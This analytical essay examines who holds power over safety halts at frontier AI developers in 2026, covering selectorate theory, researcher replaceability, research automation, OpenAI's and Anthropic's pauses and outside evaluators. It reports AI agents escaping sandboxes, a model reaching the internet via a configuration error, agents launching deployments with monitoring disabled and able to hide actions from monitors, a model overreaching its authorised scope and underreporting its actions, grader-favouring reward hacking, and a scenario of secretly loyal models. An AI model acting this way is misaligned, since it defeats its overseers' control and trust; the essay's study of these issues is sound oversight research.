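The evidence for selectorate theory is weaker than its popularity suggests. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone, 2008) re-examined the 2003 book's statistics on countries. Democracies tend to have large winning coalitions, so it is hard to tell whether a good result, such as more spending on public services, comes from the coalition's size or another feature of democracy. The book used a technique called residualization, which in effect attributed everything that coalition size and democracy had in common to coalition size. When Clarke and Stone used what they considered the correct method, the most important findings in two of the book's main chapters disappeared.

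The theory's four creators accepted the criticism of residualization but replied that new tests without the technique still supported the theory. The dispute concerns countries, so neither side's results are much evidence about a company with a few thousand employees. Because the theory is disputed, we should treat it as a way of organising questions about OpenAI, not as an established law.

The Independent Institute's mostly favourable review also criticised the book for sometimes seeming to explain historical events after the fact instead of deducing them from the model. It is easy to do the same with November 2023. Anyone who knows how it ended can define the winning coalition as the staff plus Microsoft, but on the Friday a reasonable observer might have counted four directors and concluded that Altman would not return.

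Companies also differ from dictatorships in two ways that reduce the loyalty premium. A new dictator can take away everything his predecessor gave a supporter, but courts normally protect an employee's vested shares, so only her future grants are at risk. She can also leave for another company. If it would give her a benefit of 8 a year instead of 10, she loses only 2 a year from exclusion, and at W/S = 0.1 the premium falls from 81 to 16.2. The same comparison between her current benefit and her outside offer determines whether she fears dismissal.

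The model also assumes that nobody has authority over the leader and her supporters, whereas shareholders can usually get a chief executive replaced even if her staff adore her. OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders in 2023, which may have made the employees and Microsoft unusually important. A staff letter might achieve much less at a company with a controlling shareholder, because employees would have to persuade someone who can't be outvoted, although they could still leave.

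### What a leader could impose in the name of safety

A halt reduces the coalition's benefits now, and a rival for the chief executive's job can promise to end it. The loyalty premium is a rough limit on the loss the chief executive can ask each supporter to accept. Suppose she and the rival otherwise offer the same benefits, and the halt reduces each supporter's benefits by 30 this year. Supporters with a premium of 81 or 45 will stay with her, but those with a good outside offer, whose premium is 16.2, will not. In the full model the limit is lower, because she may already be using her supporters' loyalty to give them less. She would then have to give up some of what she keeps for herself to make up for their losses from the halt.

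The same loyalty would let her ignore a safety warning, since her supporters have reason to stay either way. A small, dependent coalition leaves the leader free to choose whether to act on safety concerns.

She could compensate the people she needs most. If a halt delays $50,000 of pay for each person, compensating 100 essential researchers would cost $5 million. Compensating 4,000 employees would cost $200 million, so with a coalition that size she has to rely more on benefits they all share. A convincing explanation of the danger may be the cheapest of these, but it has to convince the coalition in particular. In the example with the $1,000 budget, the ten supporters would choose $100 each over a public good worth $20 to every person on Earth.

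The chief executive would have some advantages that OpenAI's directors lacked in 2023. She knows the research leaders, can prepare them for bad news before she announces it, and controls the grants. Before halting training, she should also secure the directors' support, because a rival who wants to end the halt would need their votes. If the board, the safety staff and a few respected capability researchers support her, opponents will find it harder to gather signatures against the halt. The petition on pacing suggests that such researchers exist, though signing a petition is easier than giving up a training run.

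OpenAI's halts in 2026 were consistent with this. No public revolt like that of 2023 followed the two-week training pause or the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. Both halts left the company in business and its shares valuable, and the summer's break-in had given staff an obvious reason for caution. The halts are decent evidence that a chief executive can impose a limited delay, but little evidence about whether she could impose a year-long one, during which competitors could release better models and offer her best researchers higher salaries and the chance to keep training models.

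A chief executive could impose a halt more easily if every developer observed it, because unhappy researchers couldn't escape it by changing employers and a rival executive couldn't credibly promise to be the exception. If her company halts alone, her position depends heavily on how many people could do the essential work. Suppose she needs 100 researchers. If only 200 people in the world are good enough, W/S (the share of potential supporters she needs) is 0.5, and each researcher knows that any new leader would probably want him. If 1,000 are good enough, W/S is 0.1 and each researcher has more to fear from a change of leader. Automating research would further increase her freedom to halt or to press on.

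## How replaceable researchers and engineers are

A company's teams differ in how many people could replace them and in how much damage they could do by stopping work. In *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (1971), David Hickson and four colleagues proposed that a department gains power if it copes with an uncertainty that affects the rest of the organisation, if its work is central, and if nobody else can easily do it.

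Hickson and colleagues divided centrality into how many other departments depend on a department's work and how soon the organisation's output would suffer if that work stopped. A payroll office serves every department, but a factory could keep running for a while if its payroll office went on strike. They also stressed that facing uncertainty gives a department no power unless it can reduce that uncertainty for others.

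The best-known example is a state tobacco monopoly that the French sociologist Michel Crozier described in *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964). Rules covered almost everything in its factories except machine breakdowns. Only maintenance workers could repair the machines, and production workers had to make up the lost time, so production workers depended on the maintenance workers' goodwill. The maintenance workers protected this position by teaching repairs in person, and written instructions and blueprints had disappeared from the factories.

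In 1974, several members of Hickson's group tested the theory on 28 departments in seven manufacturing companies and found that coping with uncertainty best predicted a department's power. The sample was small and came from a very different industry, so the theory is more useful for deciding what to ask about an AI developer than for ranking its teams precisely.

### Pretraining, evaluation and policy teams

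| Team | Uncertainty it deals with | What stops if the team stops | Who could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Whether an expensive training run will produce a better model | Work on the next model, almost at once | Few people, many of them at rival developers |
| Evaluation | How dangerous a model is | A launch, if the rules require test results | Outside evaluators, with less access |
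| Policy | What governments will demand | Little, unless a filing or hearing is due | Law firms and lobbyists |

The pretraining team does well on all three tests. Like Crozier's maintenance workers, it may also keep some of its knowledge unwritten, since an engineer can often sense why a run is failing before she can explain it.

An evaluation team has more trouble with the first test. If it reports that a model might be dangerous, it gives executives a new uncertainty, and they may feel the team has made their problem worse. The team copes with that uncertainty only if it can also say how to settle the question or which safeguard would be enough. The team's centrality depends mostly on whether the company's rules require its approval for a launch.

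A policy team becomes important when something goes wrong. California's lawsuit against OpenAI probably made executives listen more carefully to people who understand regulators, and the Hugging Face break-in probably had the same effect for safety staff. OpenAI's documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any of its major research areas, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*. The company hired new people and moved existing researchers into the area. That makes safety work more central, but more people now know how to do it, so each of them becomes easier to replace.

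### Pay and movement between developers

The most reliable figures on pay come from Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing. On 30 June 2026, its outstanding stock options were worth $98.2 billion more than they would cost to exercise, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Options accounting for about $50.1 billion of this had already vested, so they give holders little reason to stay. In April, current and former employees and other selected shareholders sold $4.66 billion of shares.

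Anthropic's expense for stock-based pay reached $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. The workforce roughly tripled over a similar period, so the expense per employee more than doubled. This doesn't prove that staff became harder to keep, because a rising share price makes each new grant cost more. The filing also doesn't show how the equity is divided between, say, pretraining researchers and recruiters.

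Figures on movement between developers are older and come from outside the companies. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, estimated in May 2025 that 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. The figure was 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. At these rates, about 11% of those hires left Anthropic each year and 18% left OpenAI. SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Anthropic has grown so much since then that these rates may no longer hold.

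Press reports about individual offers are even weaker evidence. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers hundreds of millions of dollars. Dario Amodei refused to match such offers and said several employees "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg". Sam Altman said none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. Both had reason to play down their losses, and at least two Anthropic engineers reportedly moved to Meta.

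This competition gives researchers good outside options, but a developer may still be able to survive without them. OpenAI lost about a third of those early hires within two years and kept releasing leading models. The investor who wrote for Brookings notes that when researchers resign over a company's direction, others take their place, often with similar ideas. He adds that many of these jobs require doctorates, which take years to earn, so it is hard to recruit quickly. Most individual researchers are therefore replaceable, but a company can cope with gradual departures much more easily than with the same number in a weekend.

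Junior staff have the weakest position. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% to 9% between early 2025 and 2026, citing a study the company published. Around a third of its machine-learning managers said they were hiring less because of AI. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* notes that technical hiring still grew in absolute terms, so what changed was whom the company wanted. Mint's *AI automation reshapes recruitment as Anthropic sees entry-level hiring drop to 9%* quotes the study as saying that managers increasingly chose people for their "judgment and commitment". If other developers do the same, fewer people will learn the work, and experienced researchers could become scarcer for a few years.

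### Automated research and the threat to leave

A researcher's threat to leave works only if the company can't get the work done another way, and AI agents could eventually do that work. If agents can do 40% of a junior researcher's work this year and 60% next year, the company will lose less when a junior researcher quits next year than it would now. A developer that has sold shares to the public also has to satisfy investors, who may not care what its researchers want. Some industry observers concluded in early 2026 that safety staff had only about twelve months to turn their bargaining power into lasting protections.

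But whether agents can replace capability researchers may matter more than whether they can replace safety staff. If developers fund safety research partly to keep their best capability researchers happy, safety staff depend on those researchers' power, and automating safety work would change little until agents could replace the capability researchers too. Safety work may also be unusually hard to hand over to agents, because someone has to check whether they are trustworthy.

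Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes the extreme case of replaceability, in which a sufficiently advanced AI workforce could replace the soldiers, officials and workers whom even dictators need, and obey only one person. Strikes would then achieve little, and the leader could eventually also replace the allies who helped her take power.

Forethought mainly discusses takeovers of governments, but it also imagines how one could begin inside a developer. A company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for stricter ethical limits, but managers persuade the company that these would reduce productivity. Later the chief executive tells the system to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to her. No other human knows about this instruction, whereas a human team asked to do the same work might have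 refused or told someone.

The argument depends on AI that surpasses the best human experts, and Forethought acknowledges that such systems would not obey a leader unconditionally by default. There would also be pressure to make them follow the law. Forethought's recommendations include independent audits for hidden loyalties and security strong enough to stop senior executives from tampering with models. Automation far short of full replacement would still weaken employees' power to delay a launch, because a chief executive who needed 20 researchers instead of 400 would have much more freedom.

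### How much developers still need people

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" here means that agents complete most of a task from a general instruction, while people supervise, correct the agents and approve the output. Anthropic said Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work the company measured.

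OpenAI found that over half of its agents' successful runs on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, according to IRTAFAX's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*. That figure covers only successes, so it understates how often the agents couldn't complete these tasks alone. In November OpenAI estimated that agents completed 35% of tasks of that length on their own, up from 13% in March. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may not come from better models, because researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate.

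The agents are also much better at some tasks than others, succeeding alone in 79% of attempts to monitor a training run but only 25% of attempts to write code for running finished models. Researchers who worked on pretraining GPT-6 Astra credited people with all the central ideas they named, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Some said they had developed ideas for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and one credited Codex with key insights. A pretraining researcher said he was better than the agents at judging which ideas deserved attention but wasn't at all sure this would last, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

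METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and found that its models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. Human researchers remained in control, and the benefit came largely from using AI as an assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Employees with access to the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. The much smaller gain in overall progress suggests that much of the process sped up far less, or that the employees were too optimistic. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, so outsiders can't fully check it.

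Researchers' preferences suggest that coding agents make them less dependent on colleagues. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep advanced coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team. Someone in a team of ten who gave that answer would be as happy with six people and the agents as with ten people alone, which implies that each person with agents is worth at least 1.7 without. The question was hypothetical, and respondents didn't have to say which colleagues they would give up.

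People who help colleagues fix problems are already losing work. OpenAI researchers now ask fewer troubleshooting questions on an internal help channel, apparently because agents do much of the debugging, and one team has ended its human-staffed support sessions, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. Crozier's maintenance workers held on to their power by keeping repairs to themselves, which is harder to do when an agent can read the code.

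Partial automation can increase the power of the people who remain. Suppose a research project takes 90 hours of coding and experiments and 10 hours of deciding what to try and checking the results. If agents cut the 90 hours to three, the project takes 13 hours, and people still do ten of them. If a researcher refuses to do her part, each day of delay now loses the company much more research. But the company also has more reason to replace her, because automating those ten hours would now shorten the project by 77%, compared with 10% before.

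At Anthropic, Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, so the researchers who make the judgements that still need a human may be very powerful for a short time. How long their power lasts depends on how quickly agents learn to make those judgements and whether executives trust the agents to do so.

### Who decides when agents prepare the decision

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) divides this transfer of work into three parts. Agents first take over execution, such as writing code, then review one another's work, and eventually decide what to research and whether to proceed with a training run or release. The researchers work at Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's outside assessors.

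Developers have automated much more of the reviewing than of the decision-making. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people review at most about one in a million of all transcripts. People, such as chief executives and members of safety committees, still make the final decisions on training and release.

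*Handoff* overstates this evidence when its summary treats the rise to 26% as meaning that developers increasingly hand over safety assessments and deployment decisions. People still approve the work at that automation level. The paper's better argument is that human approval may be a weak check. It cites a trial in which people whose AI agent had secret instructions to favour one option chose that option 86% of the time. How much the agents influenced this depends on how often people would have chosen the same option without them.

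In Aghion and Tirole's model, which Pistillo and colleagues cite, the overloaded executive described earlier would leave 90% of decisions to an agent that always had an informed proposal ready. Real authority would then pass to the agent. Whether this is good for her depends on how well the company trained the agent, which she may be unable to check independently.

Some of that authority also passes to the staff who set the agents' instructions, permissions and monitors. In at least one of Anthropic's tools, users can change which actions a safety filter blocks and which exceptions it allows. The few people who understand these controls could become the new maintenance workers, particularly if executives worry about agents misbehaving. Safety staff would be well placed to do this work, but because they would be a small group, a chief executive who wanted weaker controls could easily identify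 whom to reassign.

Pistillo and colleagues want developers to list the decisions they will never delegate. Anthropic has said it is considering mandatory human approval for some decisions but has not said which. Pistillo and colleagues also suggest inserting deliberately flawed proposals and counting how often people reject them. An executive who approved nearly all of them would clearly not be deciding much. Executives who guessed that the test was under way would look better than they should, but the results would still be more informative than a signed approval.

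### A freer hand to halt or continue

If agents did most of the research, a chief executive could impose a halt with much less resistance. Agents don't have unvested shares or job offers from Meta, and they can't threaten to resign together. She would need less support from the winning coalition of researchers described earlier, and the no-shirking condition would matter for fewer people. She might even be able to impose a year-long halt.

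A chief executive who needed fewer researchers would also have fewer colleagues able to demand a halt she didn't want. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Their signatures matter partly because the companies need many of the people who signed. If a developer needed only 50 researchers, and the chief executive had chosen them for their commitment, a protest would be much harder to organise and easier to ignore. Fewer people would know about a danger, and anyone who told the press about it would be easier to identify.

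Automation may weaken staff who want to force a halt more than it helps executives who want one. OpenAI has already halted training for two weeks with a human workforce, so automation would mainly help executives who want much longer halts. Staff, however, have few sources of leverage other than the company's need for their work. Automation is therefore likely to make safety depend more on who the chief executive is, and chief executives are not necessarily more cautious than their employees.

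A chief executive who replaced unreliable staff with agents would still depend on others. Agents need computing power, which strengthens the companies that supply it. OpenAI's researchers would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep their agents but only 30% of their computing power, which suggests that they already find computing power harder to spare. The agents may also disobey. Pistillo and colleagues report that some of OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled, so she might not be able to enforce a halt.

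Employees could use their current bargaining power to win rights that they would keep after the company needed them less. Anthropic's staff have one such right. According to thezvi, a special class of shares lets them vote on certain matters, and their votes are almost entirely in proportion to the shares employees have pledged to charity. But staff and founders voting together can overrule the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, so employees could also use this right to weaken one of the few bodies meant to restrain the company.

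## Making a halt hold

A chief executive can start a halt with little help from her staff. She can take away computing power, revoke access to a model or refuse to approve a release. Each of these works because people who want to continue lose something they need. But a halt is usually meant to give people time to test thoroughly, report candidly and repair weak safeguards, and she can't get that effort by taking something away.

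Executives have far more direct control over whether staff can use computing resources than over how much effort they put in. An engineer who has lost access to the computing cluster can't continue his run, whatever he thinks of the decision. To cut off access, the chief executive needs only the few people who manage the accounts and machines, and they can show her that the chips are idle. Testing needs many more people, and their effort is much harder to check.

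Suppose, with invented numbers, that evaluators who search eagerly have a 5% chance each day of finding a serious hidden flaw, while evaluators who only run the required tests have a 1% chance. Over a 14-day halt, the eager team has a 51% chance of finding the flaw and the reluctant team has a 13% chance. The reluctant team would need about ten weeks to reach 51%. The chief executive could therefore enforce the full halt and still learn very little if the evaluators are reluctant.

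If this argument is right, the 2026 halts should have started quickly where they removed something, but progressed slowly where they depended on repairs.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI said on 18 August that it had responded to the Hugging Face break-in by immediately pausing its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, but the rest took much longer because staff had to isolate jobs from one another and from the internet, remove shared services that might be vulnerable, and cut back the permissions that accounts held all the time. At the time of the announcement, a significant number of jobs were still waiting to move to environments that met the new standard.

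This fits the prediction, though slow repairs don't show that anyone was reluctant. The engineering was hard, and OpenAI said it had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Outsiders can't tell how much goodwill affected the pace of the work.

The two-week pause in training was also only partial. OpenAI held back its largest planned run but continued smaller ones, which it used to judge whether the large run would be safe to start. Some training and testing of Astra continued too, in environments that met the strictest requirements.

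An executive can withhold computing power only from runs she knows about. Before the break-in, OpenAI mainly monitored frontier training and employees' use of frontier models, and it did not monitor every run that used tools. The new system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects something worrying, and staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. A dangerous run could therefore continue for about an hour after detection even if everyone met both targets.

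The announcement does not identify who decided on the pause. Jakub Pachocki and Mia Glaese explained the measures to reporters, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, but Altman or a group of executives may have made the decision. OpenAI ended the halt in stages. METR investigated the break-in, but no outside body appears to have confirmed which runs stopped or whether they remained stopped.

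OpenAI paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This pause covered reinforcement learning and employees' use of the company's frontier models and ended on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", Associated Press (2026) reported, a condition that did not require anyone outside the company to agree.

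To test the new safeguards, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents got out of sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They exploited misconfigured OpenAI services and previously unknown flaws in open-source software. Staff then patched software, tightened limits on network access, and improved the systems for monitoring agents and shutting them down.

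This exercise shows that an executive has more direct control over her employees' access than over her models' access. She can cut off an engineer with one change to his account. To keep a capable model off the internet, engineers have to get many settings right, and a single mistake caused the September pause. As models get better at finding such mistakes, withholding access from them will depend more on people's careful work.

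She could try to rely less on people by giving the careful work to agents. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. But she would then depend on the agents' effort. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI as showing that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over those stated by OpenAI's leaders. An agent with this tendency might search hard for the flaws that earn it a high score and overlook others.

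OpenAI reported that its tests had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. There could still have been harder routes, or easy ones that the monitors would detect. The closest thing to an outside check was a three-week exercise in which, according to METR, one employee each from METR and Redwood attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

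The company disclosed on 23 October that training had resumed 22 days earlier. At the end of the month, House Democrats asked Altman to keep the pause. They may have had other restrictions in mind, but outsiders can hardly help enforce a halt if they don't know whether it is still in effect.

### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, and moving engineers at Anthropic

Of the halts in 2026, the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra needed the least cooperation to enforce, because OpenAI only had to keep the model out of its products. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had fallen short on staying within what users authorised and on telling them what it had done. Associated Press reported that the concerns came from OpenAI's researchers. If so, the leadership acted on a problem that staff had reported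 candidly, which it had not done when employees asked for better monitoring.

OpenAI's reasons are not quite consistent. Tom Duff Gordon told British MPs that the model had not refused enough, but a model can refuse every harmful request and still take unauthorised steps while carrying out a harmless one. Both faults may have been present. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* quotes Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, who welcomed the decision but pointed out that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by scope and authorisation. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, also supported the decision and added that the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm.

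Repairing the model is much harder. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, so its main improvement, persistence, and its main fault, overreach, may have had the same cause. An executive can't remove that trade-off by giving an order. She needs capability staff who will look for a way to keep the persistence without the overreach, and who will say so if they can't find one.

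They could also end the halt by improving only the score. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared may leave the problem in place, and he wanted evidence that any improvement held beyond those tests. Only a fairly conscientious team would look for that evidence when a better score was already enough to get the model released.

Withholding the release did not stop OpenAI's other research, and its researchers have since described developing ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra. Employees can also still use a model that is withheld from customers. The September pause did restrict internal use, but OpenAI lifted that restriction for its frontier models on 1 October.

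Anthropic announced a pause of its own at the end of August. It had stopped training for several weeks in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks, with tools and scoring, that a model practises on. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Two weeks earlier, the company had said it would not need to pause its most capable models. Strictly speaking, the two statements are compatible, because a model can keep training in other environments while the risky ones are closed.

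Anthropic could close a training environment or take engineers off a product without persuading anyone, because both are forms of withholding. Whether the 150 engineers then did good security work depended on their skill and interest, and on whether experienced security staff had time to teach them. Anthropic deserves some credit for committing so many people to repairs, but the headcount doesn't show what they repaired. METR's reviews that autumn covered the misalignment and automated research sections of Anthropic's August risk report. Such reviews are useful, but checking that a particular training environment stayed closed is a different task.

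### What a checkable answer needs

Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI companies to tell the public who can say no to a model, and they set four requirements for the answer. It must name a person, not a committee or job title, as the decision owner. It must give the date the arrangement takes effect and include a number that someone else can measure, such as how long the checking took. It must also describe a stop that someone has used or has tested under independent observation, or admit that neither has happened.

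The test was designed for standing arrangements, but it is also useful for comparing individual halts. A dash in the table marks something unconfirmed.

| Halt | Named decision owner | Date | Number | Stop used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | None in the announcement | Announced 18 August; largest run restarted 28 August | Two weeks without reinforcement learning on models for deployment | Yes |
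| OpenAI's September pause | — | About 20 September to 1 October | 11 days | Yes |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | —; Jain gave the reasons | Announced 28 September | — | Yes |
| Anthropic's pause | — | Announced at the end of August | About 150 engineers moved | Yes |

The companies do best on the last requirement. They did stop things, at some loss to themselves, which is better evidence of control than a committee's unused power. They do worst on naming a decision owner. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI left the final decision to its "leadership," the sort of collective name that Rosenbacke and colleagues reject.

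They want a named decision-maker because it can otherwise be unclear who in a group is responsible. Under their proposal, a company would record each important decision before acting on it, including who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether anyone could still reverse it. The public would see who made the decision but not who objected, so a junior employee could object without suffering for it. The records would also cover earlier choices, such as which incidents the company treated as minor, because hundreds of these can determine whether a release goes ahead before anyone formally approves it.

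The name on a record could still mislead readers about who made the decision. If Greg Brockman and Dane Stuckey make many of OpenAI's security decisions, a record signed by Altman would show only who had formal authority. The proposed list of people who supplied evidence and raised objections would help, if the company filled it in honestly.

The companies mostly published figures on the length and cost of their halts. These help show that a halt was expensive, but an expensive halt can still be incomplete. Two other figures would be better evidence of whether it held: the time from the order until the last covered run stopped, and the number of exemptions requested and granted. To measure effort, a company could publish how many serious problems its staff found during the halt and how many remained when it ended. A high count might reflect careful searching or a badly built system, so the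 company would need to explain it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also want companies to decide in advance what staff must complete before a paused activity can resume. A company might require its evaluators to finish certain tests and review every serious incident. Such a rule would be stricter than OpenAI's promise to resume when it felt confident. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that somebody would still have to judge whether the company had met the conditions, and they would give this job to an outside supervisor. But an executive who wrote the rule before the halt could not quietly relax it later under pressure from customers and investors.

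### Risk officers and rocket engineers

Independence might help a halt to hold, because someone who gains nothing from a launch can refuse it more easily. The best-known evidence comes from banks. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), the economists Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied just over 70 large American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010 and gave each a yearly score called the risk management index.

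The index measured how much standing a bank gave the people who monitored its risks. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was a senior executive and among its five best-paid, and if the officer's pay was closer to the chief executive's. It also scored higher if the board's risk committee met often and included an independent director with banking experience. The index combined these facts statistically into one number.

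Banks with a higher index before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better profits and share returns, and lower tail risk during it. Ellul and Yerramilli measured tail risk from how far a bank's shares fell on their worst days. Over the whole period, a higher index in one year also went with lower tail risk in the next. The chief executive's caution could explain the lower risk, though, because a cautious chief executive may both appoint a powerful risk officer and take fewer risks. Ellul and Yerramilli used several statistical methods to allow for this, but a study of this kind can't rule it out.

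The comparison with AI is weaker still because a bank's risk officer can draw on decades of data about bad loans, while an AI evaluator may have to judge a danger that has never occurred. The bank also bears much of the loss when a loan fails, whereas much of the harm from AI could fall on people outside the company. And because a risk officer mainly limits risks, for instance by capping a trader's bets, the study is better evidence about refusing risks than about finding unfamiliar ones. Its most useful lesson for AI companies is probably about rank. These risk officers were well-paid employees of the bank, so the study suggests that a safety leader inside a company can matter if she is senior enough for others to take her seriously.

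The launch of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 shows how a company can reverse its own refusal. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, worried that cold would stiffen the rubber rings that sealed the boosters' joints. On the evening before the launch, the company advised NASA not to fly if the joints were colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature of any earlier flight. NASA officials objected strongly, though one of them also said he would not launch against the company's advice.

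Thiokol's managers asked for a few minutes to talk among themselves. Jerald Mason, a senior executive, told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then decided without the engineers and told NASA it could launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight the next day, killing all seven people on board. The presidential commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position "to accommodate a major customer".

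Rosenbacke and colleagues offer the rocket launch as a model of good control, because launch staff poll every station and a single "no-go" halts the launch. Challenger had such a procedure, but Thiokol withdrew its objection before the final poll, and the most senior officials responsible for the launch never heard about it. A veto protects people only if its holder stands by it under pressure and the objection reaches the people making the final decision.

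The pressure worked partly by reversing the burden of proof. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that they usually had to prove a launch was safe, but that night they had to prove it was unsafe. They had too little data to do so. Evaluators at an AI company face the same difficulty if the company will launch a model unless they can show it is dangerous.

Thiokol was a NASA contractor and feared losing its customer. An AI company's evaluators usually share an employer with the team that wants to launch, so the pressure on them is more direct but may also be easier for a sympathetic executive to remove. The Thiokol engineers lost the argument even though they could name a physical cause and a temperature, and waiting for a warmer day would have removed that danger. Evaluators who are uneasy about a model often have neither a known cause nor a date by which the problem will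 pass, so many will have a weaker case than the engineers did.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a less familiar explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that the managers broke no rules. Shuttles had returned safely with damaged seals for several years, and NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to accept the damage. Her account suggests that independence may not be enough if reviewers are as used to the warning signs as everyone else. It also gives AI companies a reason to bring in people who haven't spent years watching agents misbehave harmlessly.

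### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Both Anthropic and OpenAI brought in outside evaluators in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI signed up four organisations for narrower assignments. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own, and that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess.

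| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it can examine | Most internal systems | Models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Selected models and OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI can withhold information for security, commercial or technical reasons | Narrower than METR's own proposal | Six weeks |
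| What it can publish | Its findings, with narrow redactions that it can publicly question | Its conclusions, though OpenAI can ask it to leave out evidence | — | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Known right to stop a run or release | None | None | None | None |

METR has the strongest position among Anthropic's evaluators. The company can't veto METR's conclusions about its risks, incidents or practices. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.

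Reuters had reported earlier that week that both companies initially wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared exposing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. Both companies still choose their own evaluators, so an organisation that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism.

OpenAI keeps more control over the people involved. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the company limits which employees the assessors may talk to and, in many cases, approves each member of an assessor's team. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo has to go through the company to follow up on confidential information. But OpenAI agreed not to hide information merely because it is unfavourable,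 and Apollo can explain publicly how any redaction affects its conclusions. METR can also decide what to look for within the training run it examines.

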